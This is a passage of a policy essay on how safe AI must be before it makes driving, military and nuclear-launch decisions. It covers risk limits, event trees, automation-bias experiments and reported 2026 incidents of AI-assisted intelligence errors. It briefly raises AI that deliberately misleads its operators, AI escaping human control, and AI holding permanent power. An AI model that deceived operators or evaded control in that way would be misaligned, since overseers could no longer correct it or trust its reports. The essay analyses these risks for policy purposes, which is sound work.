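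The dispute over exactly how much safer self-driving cars must be than human drivers may soon matter less. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo that found its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. On that measure, the cars are more than six times as safe, which would satisfy even the Chinese and South Korean respondents. The department cautions that this is the record of one operator in the United States.

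### Who bears the remaining risk

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to positive risk balance because average safety can improve while some people become less safe, and because a good average can hide negligent driving. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Wu (2023) treat how deployment is governed as the leading ethical issue, and ask who decides what is "safe enough" and on what data.

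Suppose human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and self-driving cars would kill 30 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30 percent, but pedestrian deaths would double. A large safety margin might not fix this. Cars that were four times as safe as people would still kill 25, and if all 25 were pedestrians, more pedestrians would die than before. An overall margin alone would rule that out only if total deaths fell to 20 or fewer. For a group that now suffers one of the 100 deaths, the cars would have to be 100 times as safe as people. Requiring that no group becomes less safe is much simpler, and the British draft principles come close to this with an instruction to manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

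So far the evidence on this point favours the cars. Waymo claims 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists, although a regulator would also need to check smaller groups, such as children or wheelchair users. Pedestrians and cyclists may want a smaller safety margin than drivers do, since careless drivers endanger them most. A 2018 study found that both groups viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026).

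The argument about negligence is harder to answer with statistics. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use 30 years of safe driving as a defence. An AI commander might reduce civilian deaths overall but still bomb a hospital on evidence that any competent officer would have rejected. A supporter of parity could reply that the law should punish the company and make it fix the fault, but leave the AI in place if humans doing the same job would kill more people. That is a reasonable answer for cars and perhaps for some military decisions, but it doesn't work for a needless nuclear strike, because there may be no court left to hold the company liable.

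### What a margin costs

People who would accept AI that is only as safe as humans answer all of these arguments by pointing to the harm done by waiting, which Kalra and Groves estimated for self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, an AI that replaced them today would also cause 100, and testing alone lowers the AI's figure by 10 a year. Suppose also that everyone would switch to the AI on the day of its release. If the AI must be safer than people by some margin before release, each year of waiting leaves more preventable deaths than the year before, so the total harm grows faster than the wait.

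| Required safety | Years of waiting | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as people | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as safe | 5 | 125 |
| Four times as safe | 7.5 | 281 |
| Ten times as safe | 9 | 405 |

Waiting for the AI to go from four times to ten times as safe as people adds only a year and a half, but it leads to almost as many avoidable deaths as the first five years did. By then the AI is so much safer than people that each further month of human driving causes many deaths it could have prevented.

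Waiting for a safer AI leader could also increase the risk of war, if the early estimate of the current AI's safety is right. At the earlier figure of a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war under human leaders, the chance of war over ten years is 9.6 percent. If the AI's yearly risk is half that, as estimated, the chance is 4.9 percent, so waiting a decade for a better AI adds 4.7 percentage points. But if the AI's true risk is 2 percent a year, and nobody notices or can take its authority back, the chance is 18.3 percent, which is 8.7 points worse than under human leaders. If these are the only two possibilities, waiting is better when the chance that the estimate is wrong is above about 35 percent. It's hard to argue that the chance of error is much lower than that for an AI that has never handled a real crisis.

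### A careful and competent leader

Requiring AI to be five times as safe as a president means little if nobody knows how safe a president is. The British approach to cars avoids this problem by describing good driving instead of counting crashes, and it might be possible to describe a careful and competent leader in the same way.

Even for drivers, "careful and competent" is a vague description. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) covers six workshops with 84 people, who mostly supported the phrase once they understood that it meant better than average. They said such drivers anticipate hazards, follow the rules and stay calm, and agreed that arriving without incident isn't enough if the driver broke rules on the way. But one participant complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Another thought that half of all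 drivers already qualify, whereas the researchers recommend criteria that only the very best drivers would meet. Regulators can define the phrase more precisely because driving has tests and examiners. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Nobody tests presidents on how carefully they make decisions, but a panel of former officials could write a list of careful behaviours: looking for a second source before acting on a warning, hearing from advisers who disagree, keeping open the option of waiting, and knowing which facts would change the decision. Many people would accept such a list, and an AI could be tested against it in simulations. But the list leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding when to stop checking and act. The same decision to wait for more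 evidence makes a president look wise if the alarm is false and negligent if it is real.

There are too few historical cases to establish what a competent leader would have done. Only 14 people have been US president since the first use of a nuclear weapon, and few of them faced comparable crises. Engineers have methods for estimating how often people make mistakes on specific tasks, and nuclear plants use them. But Xiao and colleagues report that good data are scarce and that the estimates depend on expert judgement. These methods might give a usable error rate for an officer reading a warning display, but deciding whether to go to war is a much less standardised task.

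The British standard also rests on the assumption that cars that drive like careful people will be about as safe as careful people. An AI might copy the visible habits of a careful person and still fail in ways that no careful person would. The government can check the assumption against crash records each year and withdraw its approval if the cars do badly. An AI leader could pass every item on the panel's list, but it might take decades to see enough real crises to tell whether the list measured the right things.

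## The case for a fixed risk limit, whatever the human record

A regulator who can't tell how safe human leaders are could require only that the AI's risk be below a fixed limit. US regulators tried something like this for nuclear power plants, where they also had very few accidents to learn from.

### How nuclear regulators chose a number

Until the 1970s, American officials judged a reactor by imagining serious accidents and requiring equipment to prevent or contain each one. They had no method for estimating how likely the accidents were and never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?", according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

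In 1972 the US government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. It took 60 people three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which combined two methods. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and traces the broken pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on pumps and valves, so they could estimate how often an emergency cooling system would fail even if none ever had.

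Multiplying the probabilities along one path of an event tree gives the chance of the accident that path describes, and adding up the paths gives the total. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). For 100 reactors, that is a chance of 1 in 200 each year. The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether this was acceptable.

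Critics attacked the study, partly because its summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the NRC's historian, outside reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disowned the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. By the study's estimate, even 100 reactors would have had only about a 2 percent chance of a core melt in four years, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low. But the study had correctly identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major dangers. Event trees may therefore be more useful for finding weak points than for calculating total risk.

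The accident revived interest in numerical goals. In 1973 government staff had suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, and in 1976 an advisory committee had proposed the same figure for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1986 the NRC set out a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years.

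Under the same policy, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. At the accidental death rate in Rasmussen's study, 1 in 1,600 a year, the limit would be about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The policy also said that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, which is close to a parity standard.

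The one-in-a-million figure proved hard to use. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release", concluded that the figure was far stricter than the health goals, and stopped in 1993 with the Commission's approval. They turned to two simpler targets: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and failure of the containment building in no more than a tenth of those cases. Together these allow one containment failure per 100,000 reactor-years, although not every failure would cause a large release. The Commission had also decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC, the usual model for a fixed limit, therefore used its numerical targets mainly to judge whether its rules were strict enough, and did not require each plant to prove that it met the targets.

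### A limit for nuclear command

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit on the risk from the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. They borrow the NRC's example of a skydiving regulator, which could require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the maker choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. Similarly, countries could agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and each could decide how to meet it. The limit would apply whether a country uses "floppy disks or frontier AI". Saltini and Pan think a promise of human control gives a false sense of security if nobody checks how much it reduces the risk.

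They suggest an event tree that starts with an AI hallucination, here a false report of an attack. Backup systems might correct the report automatically, or officers might catch the error by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the report leads to a recommendation to strike. The table adds the leader's decision as a final step, and all its probabilities are invented.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance per year of getting this far |
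|---|---|---|
| The AI reports an attack that isn't happening | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| Backup systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officers check the sensor data but miss the error | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The leader orders a strike | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With three safeguards in place, the risk from this system is still ten times the example limit. The country could meet the limit by removing the AI from the warning system or by strengthening a safeguard. It might also add a second, well-tested AI as a backup. If that lowered the chance of backup failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, the total risk would fall to 1 in 20 million. But the limit covers all the ways an accident could start, including a hacked sensor or a misread military exercise, so the risk from hallucinations alone has to be lower than the limit.

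Removing the AI might not bring the risk within the limit either. If an older system produced one false alarm a year and had the same safeguards, its risk would be 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the limit.

The probability at each step has to be the chance of failure when the earlier safeguards have already failed. If the officers check the "original" data on a screen that the same AI controls, their chance of missing the error might be 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20. The total would then be 1 in 100,000 again, although the country could truthfully report three safeguards.

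Analysts could estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened from evidence about each step that would lead to it. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the Concorde crash of July 2000 as an example. A tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. No Concorde had crashed before, but its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate for slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probability of the first two steps from Concorde's own record, and of the last two from fires on other aircraft. Analysts could study nuclear command in the same way, using false alarms, past crises and war games.

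Hellman warns that this is much harder for nuclear deterrence than for machinery. A cooling pump usually either works or doesn't, but crises vary in how dangerous they are, and much depends on people's choices. Of the figures in the table, engineers might be able to measure how often the AI raises false alarms, but the 1 in 50 chance that a leader orders a strike would be mostly guesswork. Changing that chance to 1 in 5 would raise the total tenfold.

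### Limits on extinction risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would set a risk limit for AI in general. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is far worse, so he concludes that its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

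Those multiples imply a present risk of about 0.1 percent a year. Some people in the industry think it is higher. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though Franzen is more worried about people using AI to hurt each other. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 percent a year, a million times the looser end of Russell's range. These estimates are personal judgments and could be badly wrong, but they would have to be too high by a huge factor for the risk to meet the limit.

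The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. He and three students at MIT call this probability the "Compton constant" in a paper, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark has estimated a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. The constant is an estimate of risk, so a limit is still needed to compare it with.

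The Compton constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American project that built the first atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said that the test would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. (The Guardian gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) But Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the project's technical analysis, which argued that the reaction was physically implausible, so there may never have been such a calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". A company that had to publish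 a Compton constant could easily make up its number too.

### When a tiny probability is too large

Kent's main subject is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999 some people feared that it could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert all the matter on Earth into more of themselves. There were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Physicists also argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so astronomers would see the effects if such collisions were dangerous. One group concluded that the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth over its ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

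Kent multiplied that figure by the world's population of about 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Governments would surely not have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If killing everyone is at least 6 billion times as bad as killing one person, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. So the bound alone could not show that the experiment was acceptable.

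Kent didn't claim the risk was that high. An upper bound is compatible with a true risk of zero, just as an AI with no failures in 300 trials might never fail. But people who rely only on a bound should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that large. The same physicists said their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but at the upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent.

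To find a better limit, Kent looked at British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept more than a one in a million chance per year of killing roughly five people. Scaling this up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per year. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the same arithmetic to AI. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But Häggström is reluctant to rule out an action on this basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat very small probabilities of enormous harm. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the arithmetic to argue for safety research, since lowering the risk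 by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8 million lives.

People who have thought about extinction risk disagree widely on how much of it is acceptable. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI because advanced AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström points out that accepting a 2 percent chance for *each* new model would make extinction more likely than not after 35 releases. The table converts each figure into expected deaths among today's 8 billion people.

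| Who gave the figure | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2 percent in total | 160 million |
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million for one test | 24,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | 8 to 80 per year |
| Kent | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | Fewer than one in 125,000 years |

A fixed limit avoids having to choose which humans to compare an AI with, but someone still has to decide what the limit is. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that Russell wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

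In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell also defended a limit of about 1 in 100 million per year by comparing it with the risk from asteroids. Kent had already criticised this "asteroid test". Almost everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't excuse itself by saying that nature kills far more. Humanity might also be able to deflect an asteroid. The comparison helps people picture a very small number but does little to justify it.

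One objection to Kent's own limit is that it ignores benefits. Kent partly accepts this, since a scientific discovery might save many lives. But leaving a collider switched off kills no one, whereas a country that refuses to let an AI control its nuclear weapons still has the weapons, and a person who might use them by mistake.

### Turning down the safer decider

Suppose, for illustration, that human control carries a 0.5 percent risk of accidental nuclear war each year. (Hellman's rough estimate for nuclear war from any cause is 1 percent.) The chance of at least one such war in 50 years is then 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. An AI ten times as safe would lower the yearly risk to 0.05 percent and the 50-year risk to about 2.5 percent. But 0.05 percent is 5,000 times the limit of 1 in 10,000,000. A country that applied the limit only to AI would reject this AI and keep human control,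 even though human control is ten times as dangerous.

This is a serious problem for a limit on AI alone, but Saltini and Pan's limit also covers human-run systems. The human system's 0.5 percent risk is 50,000 times the limit, so the country would have to improve its current system whether or not it used AI, perhaps by requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor or by giving the president more time to decide.

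Nuclear power offers some evidence that this kind of pressure works. A *Book review* of a history by Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, concludes that nuclear safety has gradually improved, largely through better quantification. The effect of quantification is hard to separate from that of the Three Mile Island accident, which frightened regulators into using it.

Improvement would also have to be very fast. In the example, five years of human control carries about the same risk as 50 years of control by the AI. Even if the limit led the country to eliminate accidental war after five years, its total risk over 50 years would be about the same as if it had switched to the AI at once, assuming that the AI's estimated risk was right. A limit that neither decider meets can show that both are too dangerous, but not which should be in charge in the meantime.

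Regulators have dealt with a similar problem by setting two risk levels. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed an upper limit for each type of risk, above which it was unacceptable, and a lower goal. Operators would keep making improvements as long as the benefits justified the cost. The British waste policy that Kent describes also had two levels, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. For nuclear command, a country might set the limit at 1 in 1,000 and the goal at 1 in 10,000,000. The AI in the example, at 1 in 2,000, would be allowed to decide but would have to improve, while the human system, at 1 in 200, would not be allowed to decide. If both were above the limit, the country would still have to put one of them in charge, and the sensible choice would be the safer one, as under the parity standard, but with an added duty to keep improving.

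A strict limit is easier to defend when society can refuse the risk. A regulator can reject a reactor because there are other ways to generate electricity, and governments could in principle ban companies from building a superintelligent AI. Aaronson would reply that refusing could also do harm if advanced AI could prevent other disasters, but that benefit is speculative. A country with nuclear weapons, by contrast, definitely needs someone to control them.

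Every version of the standard depends on estimating the risk. Under the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system met a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 per year would take 30 million years without an accident. Regulators would therefore need event trees, which can miss paths to an accident that nobody has thought of. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The risk from an AI that hackers have compromised, or one that deliberately misleads its operators, is more like sabotage than equipment failure.

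Russell would put the burden of proof on the companies, but concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that it is hard to define what "safe" means for AI. Saltini and Pan also accept that countries may find that they cannot confidently quantify the risks of AI in nuclear command, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying to quantify the risks would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. But if nobody can estimate the risk of either the AI or the human system, neither can be shown to meet a fixed limit, and governments would need some other reason to choose between them.

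## The case for keeping humans in charge, and whether their approval lowers risk

Supporters of the human-control standard argue that some decisions belong to people, regardless of who makes fewer mistakes. They usually give three reasons: someone has to answer for the decision, the people it affects have to be able to challenge and remove whoever made it, and some choices depend on values, so accuracy can't settle them. Many supporters add that human approval makes an AI safer, but that is a claim about error rates, which can be tested with evidence.

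A fair test of the three moral arguments needs an AI that is clearly more accurate than people. Suppose that over a long war, human officers would kill 100 civilians by mistake and an AI commander would kill 50.

### Someone to answer for the deaths

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience break the usual link between control and blame. Their makers can't foresee what they will do, and their operators can't fully control it, so blaming either seems unfair. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose one kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the commander who sent it didn't choose to attack those soldiers, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong,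 because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

If the AI commander is more accurate, keeping a human in charge so that someone can be held responsible would mean 50 more civilian deaths. Officers may take more care when they know they could face a court, but the figure of 100 deaths already reflects that care. The remaining benefit is having someone to blame, and few of the people at risk would accept the extra deaths for that.

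A government could also close the gap by passing a law that names a minister, before the AI makes any decisions, who will answer for all of them and must resign if the AI makes a serious mistake. That seems fair, because a minister who doubts the AI can refuse to deploy it. Imprisoning the minister for an unforeseeable mistake would be much harder to justify.

Human control doesn't guarantee accountability. An officer who has one minute to approve a strike and no way to check the information behind it may take the blame for an error they had no real chance to catch. The need for someone to be responsible is a good reason to decide in advance who will answer for an AI's decisions, but it only weakly supports having a person make each one.

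### A right to object

People also want to be able to challenge a decision and remove whoever made it. Suppose caseworkers wrongly decide 10 of every 100 benefit claims and an AI wrongly decides 5. If claimants can appeal only against the caseworkers' decisions, and appeals correct 60 percent of the errors, 4 of the caseworkers' errors remain, compared with all 5 of the AI's. Fewer people are then left with a wrong decision under the caseworkers, even though they are less accurate. But if claimants could appeal against the AI's decisions on the same terms, only 2 of its errors would remain. The example supports a right of appeal whether a person or an AI makes the first decision.

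The right to remove a government lets voters do more than correct errors. They can dismiss a competent government because they want something else, and most people in democracies wouldn't accept a king who promised better results. An AI with permanent power would face the same objection, however accurate it was. The objection would be much weaker if an elected parliament appointed the AI for a fixed term, as it might appoint the head of a central bank, and could dismiss it in practice.

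Nobody can appeal against a nuclear launch order within ten minutes, no election can reverse the result, and the foreign victims have no vote. The right to object therefore supports human control most strongly in everyday government and least strongly for nuclear launches, which is where governments have promised to keep humans in control.

### Choices that accuracy can't settle

Suppose an AI's probability estimates are perfectly calibrated, so exactly 95 percent of the warnings it rates as 95 percent likely to be real are real. Whether a president should strike back at once on such a warning depends on how bad a needless strike is compared with a missed attack. If a needless strike is *r* times as bad, striking has the lower expected loss only when the probability of a real attack is above *r*/(*r* + 1). The president should therefore strike if *r* is 15, which puts the threshold at about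 94 percent, but wait if *r* is 100, which puts it at about 99 percent.

Even with perfect estimates, someone has to choose *r*. A supporter of parity could answer that parliament should choose it and let the AI do the rest. This might improve on the present arrangement, in which a president may never have thought about *r*.

But a real crisis involves many other trade-offs, such as protecting allies or one's own citizens, and losing territory or risking a wider war. Nobody can decide all of these in advance, and an AI that settles the rest is choosing between values. It might predict what citizens would want better than the president could, which would make accuracy relevant again, but nobody could check the prediction during the crisis. This is a better reason for human control than the other two because a new law or an appeals process wouldn't solve the problem.

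### What governments have promised

In the 2022 *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement with China a valuable first step but describe progress among nuclear-armed states as modest.

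The US Congress has also called for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States voted against the resolution, which doesn't bind governments.

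The 2022 document, the statement by Biden and Xi, and the American law cover four of the nine nuclear-armed countries, not including Russia. The 2022 document mentions "informing" decisions, so it could apply to software that judges whether a warning is real. But the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision, so a president could comply with it while getting every relevant fact from an AI.

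This omission matters more than the lack of legal force. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the consensus on human control encouraging but nonbinding, and warns that it distracts from a harder problem. AI throughout the command system, and in the conventional sensors and intelligence that feed it, could make leaders overconfident about what they know.

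### Whether a leader would give up the decision

AI Frontiers argues that governments hardly need these promises, because no leader would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians trust their own judgment too much to let an AI choose even a Supreme Court justice. Voters would punish a president who proposed giving AI control of a nuclear launch, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Armies also have little practical need for AI here. They want it to find and hit thousands of moving targets, but they usually choose nuclear targets long in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published found none for making nuclear decisions.

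This argument is persuasive about a formal handover of authority, but much less so about cases where leaders keep authority only in name. AI Frontiers says leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. But an AI that supplies the evidence can shape that judgment, so a leader may never notice a disagreement. AI Frontiers also expects manoeuvring hypersonic missiles to cut decision time to less than ten minutes, which would leave a leader little chance to check the evidence.

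The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, is a partial exception. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it monitored for a nuclear attack and automatically passed launch authority to a junior official if it lost contact with the country's leaders. It was only partly automatic, because a human still made the final decision. Dead Hand also suggests why a self-confident leader might accept automation. It took no authority from leaders while they were alive and in contact, and it stopped an enemy from preventing retaliation by killing them. Some American strategists have argued that the United States needs a similar system.

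Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about countries using automation to make threats. A threat to start a nuclear war normally lacks credibility if the other side can strike back, because carrying it out would be suicidal. An automated threat might be more believable because no person would have to choose to carry it out. They tested this in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

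A survey can't show how a cabinet would react in a real war, when it would also have to judge whether Russia had the machine or was bluffing. But the result points to a disadvantage of human control, because a country that keeps its promise may give up an effective threat. Suppose automatic retaliation lowered the yearly risk of a deliberate attack from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. It would reduce the total risk of war only if the yearly chance of a mistaken launch was below 0.4 percent. In the Estonian scenario the invader benefits, so the rest of the world would have good reason to want a ban.

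### What a second check can catch

Human approval could still be a worthwhile safeguard if people catch an AI's errors. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) makes a similar argument about laboratories, where even a mediocre AI can improve safety if it notices hazards that people overlook. Suppose a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 40 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent of hazards, which is less than half of what the person misses alone.

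The result changes if their errors are related. The chance that both miss a hazard is the chance that the AI misses it, multiplied by the chance that the person then misses it too:

| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 20 percent (independent errors) | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 20 percent |
| 75 percent | 30 percent |

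Suppose the person misses 50 percent of the hazards that the AI misses, and catches all the others. The AI adds no protection in this case, and the joint failure rate is 20 percent, the same as for the person alone. This is the worst possible result if the person stays as careful as before. But people may relax when they know that an AI is also checking. If they start to miss 75 percent of what the AI misses, the two together do worse than the person did alone.

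Radpour calls uncritical deference to a wrong AI the most dangerous case. Radpour also cites some evidence for pairing humans with AI, from medical research in which AI support lowered diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

In a laboratory search for hazards, either the person or the AI can raise the alarm. If a person must approve a military strike that an AI recommends, a needless strike happens only when both are wrong, but a response to a real attack requires both to be right. With the same miss rates of 20 and 40 percent, and independent errors, the chance that at least one misses a real attack is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52 percent. That would be unacceptable for a ship defending itself against a missile seconds away, but is more tolerable for nuclear retaliation, which can wait.

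### When people trust a good record

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a situation much like the one the Soviet officer Petrov faced in 1983. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. In every crisis, they had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons and decide whether to strike first.

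One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a military AI, although the experimenter had written or altered it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable in all four for one of the two AI groups, and made an obvious mistake in one for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators pointed to a low risk, but the AI gave a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

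| What participants had seen before the fifth crisis | Share who launched a strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8 percent |
| An AI that had always been reliable | 31.4 percent |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1 percent |

Acting alone, the AI would presumably have struck every time. Human approval prevented about two-thirds of those strikes, even among people with a reason to trust the AI. But those people were more than three times as likely to strike as people who had no AI. Having a person approve an AI's advice therefore looks safer than letting the AI act alone, but more dangerous than letting a person decide without AI.

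The experiment tested only a case in which the AI's advice was wrong, so it doesn't show that people should do without AI advice altogether. Suppose that in other quiet crises, correct reassurance from an AI lowered the share of people who strike from 8.8 to 4 percent. The advice would then reduce needless strikes overall as long as the AI wrongly recommended a strike in fewer than about 18 percent of quiet crises.

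The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a group of average size, the difference between 8.8 and 31.4 percent is only eight or nine people. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and they had no reason to fear that their survey answers would kill millions. Real officers might be more careful, but they would also be under greater stress, and they might have built up trust in the system over years rather than over four examples. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from trust in any source that seems expert.

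### The report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a case in which many people relied on a false AI-assisted claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September 2026, they wrote that a report containing the claim had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

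An analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up its conclusion in the military's standard format for intelligence, which commanders are used to trusting. Menon (2026) reports in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and stopped.

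The sources are anonymous, and the military didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. One source said the mistake "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

Human review did work in the end, but only after several people had relied on the chatbot's identification of the cargo without checking it independently. Requiring another officer to approve the operation would have helped little if that officer had read the same report. The standard format probably made matters worse, because readers couldn't tell that the identification came from a chatbot and so had one less reason to doubt it.

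Careless intelligence work existed before AI. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, recalls colleagues who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Nobody has published error counts for analysts who use chatbots or for those who don't, so we can't tell which group makes more errors.

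### The school in Minab

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab with two cruise missiles on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including the more than 170 deaths given in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Klare also reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports decisions, to identify high-priority targets.

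The target information was out of date. The building had once been part of an Iranian military site, and in 2019 an American analyst noticed that it had changed. But the analyst recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database.

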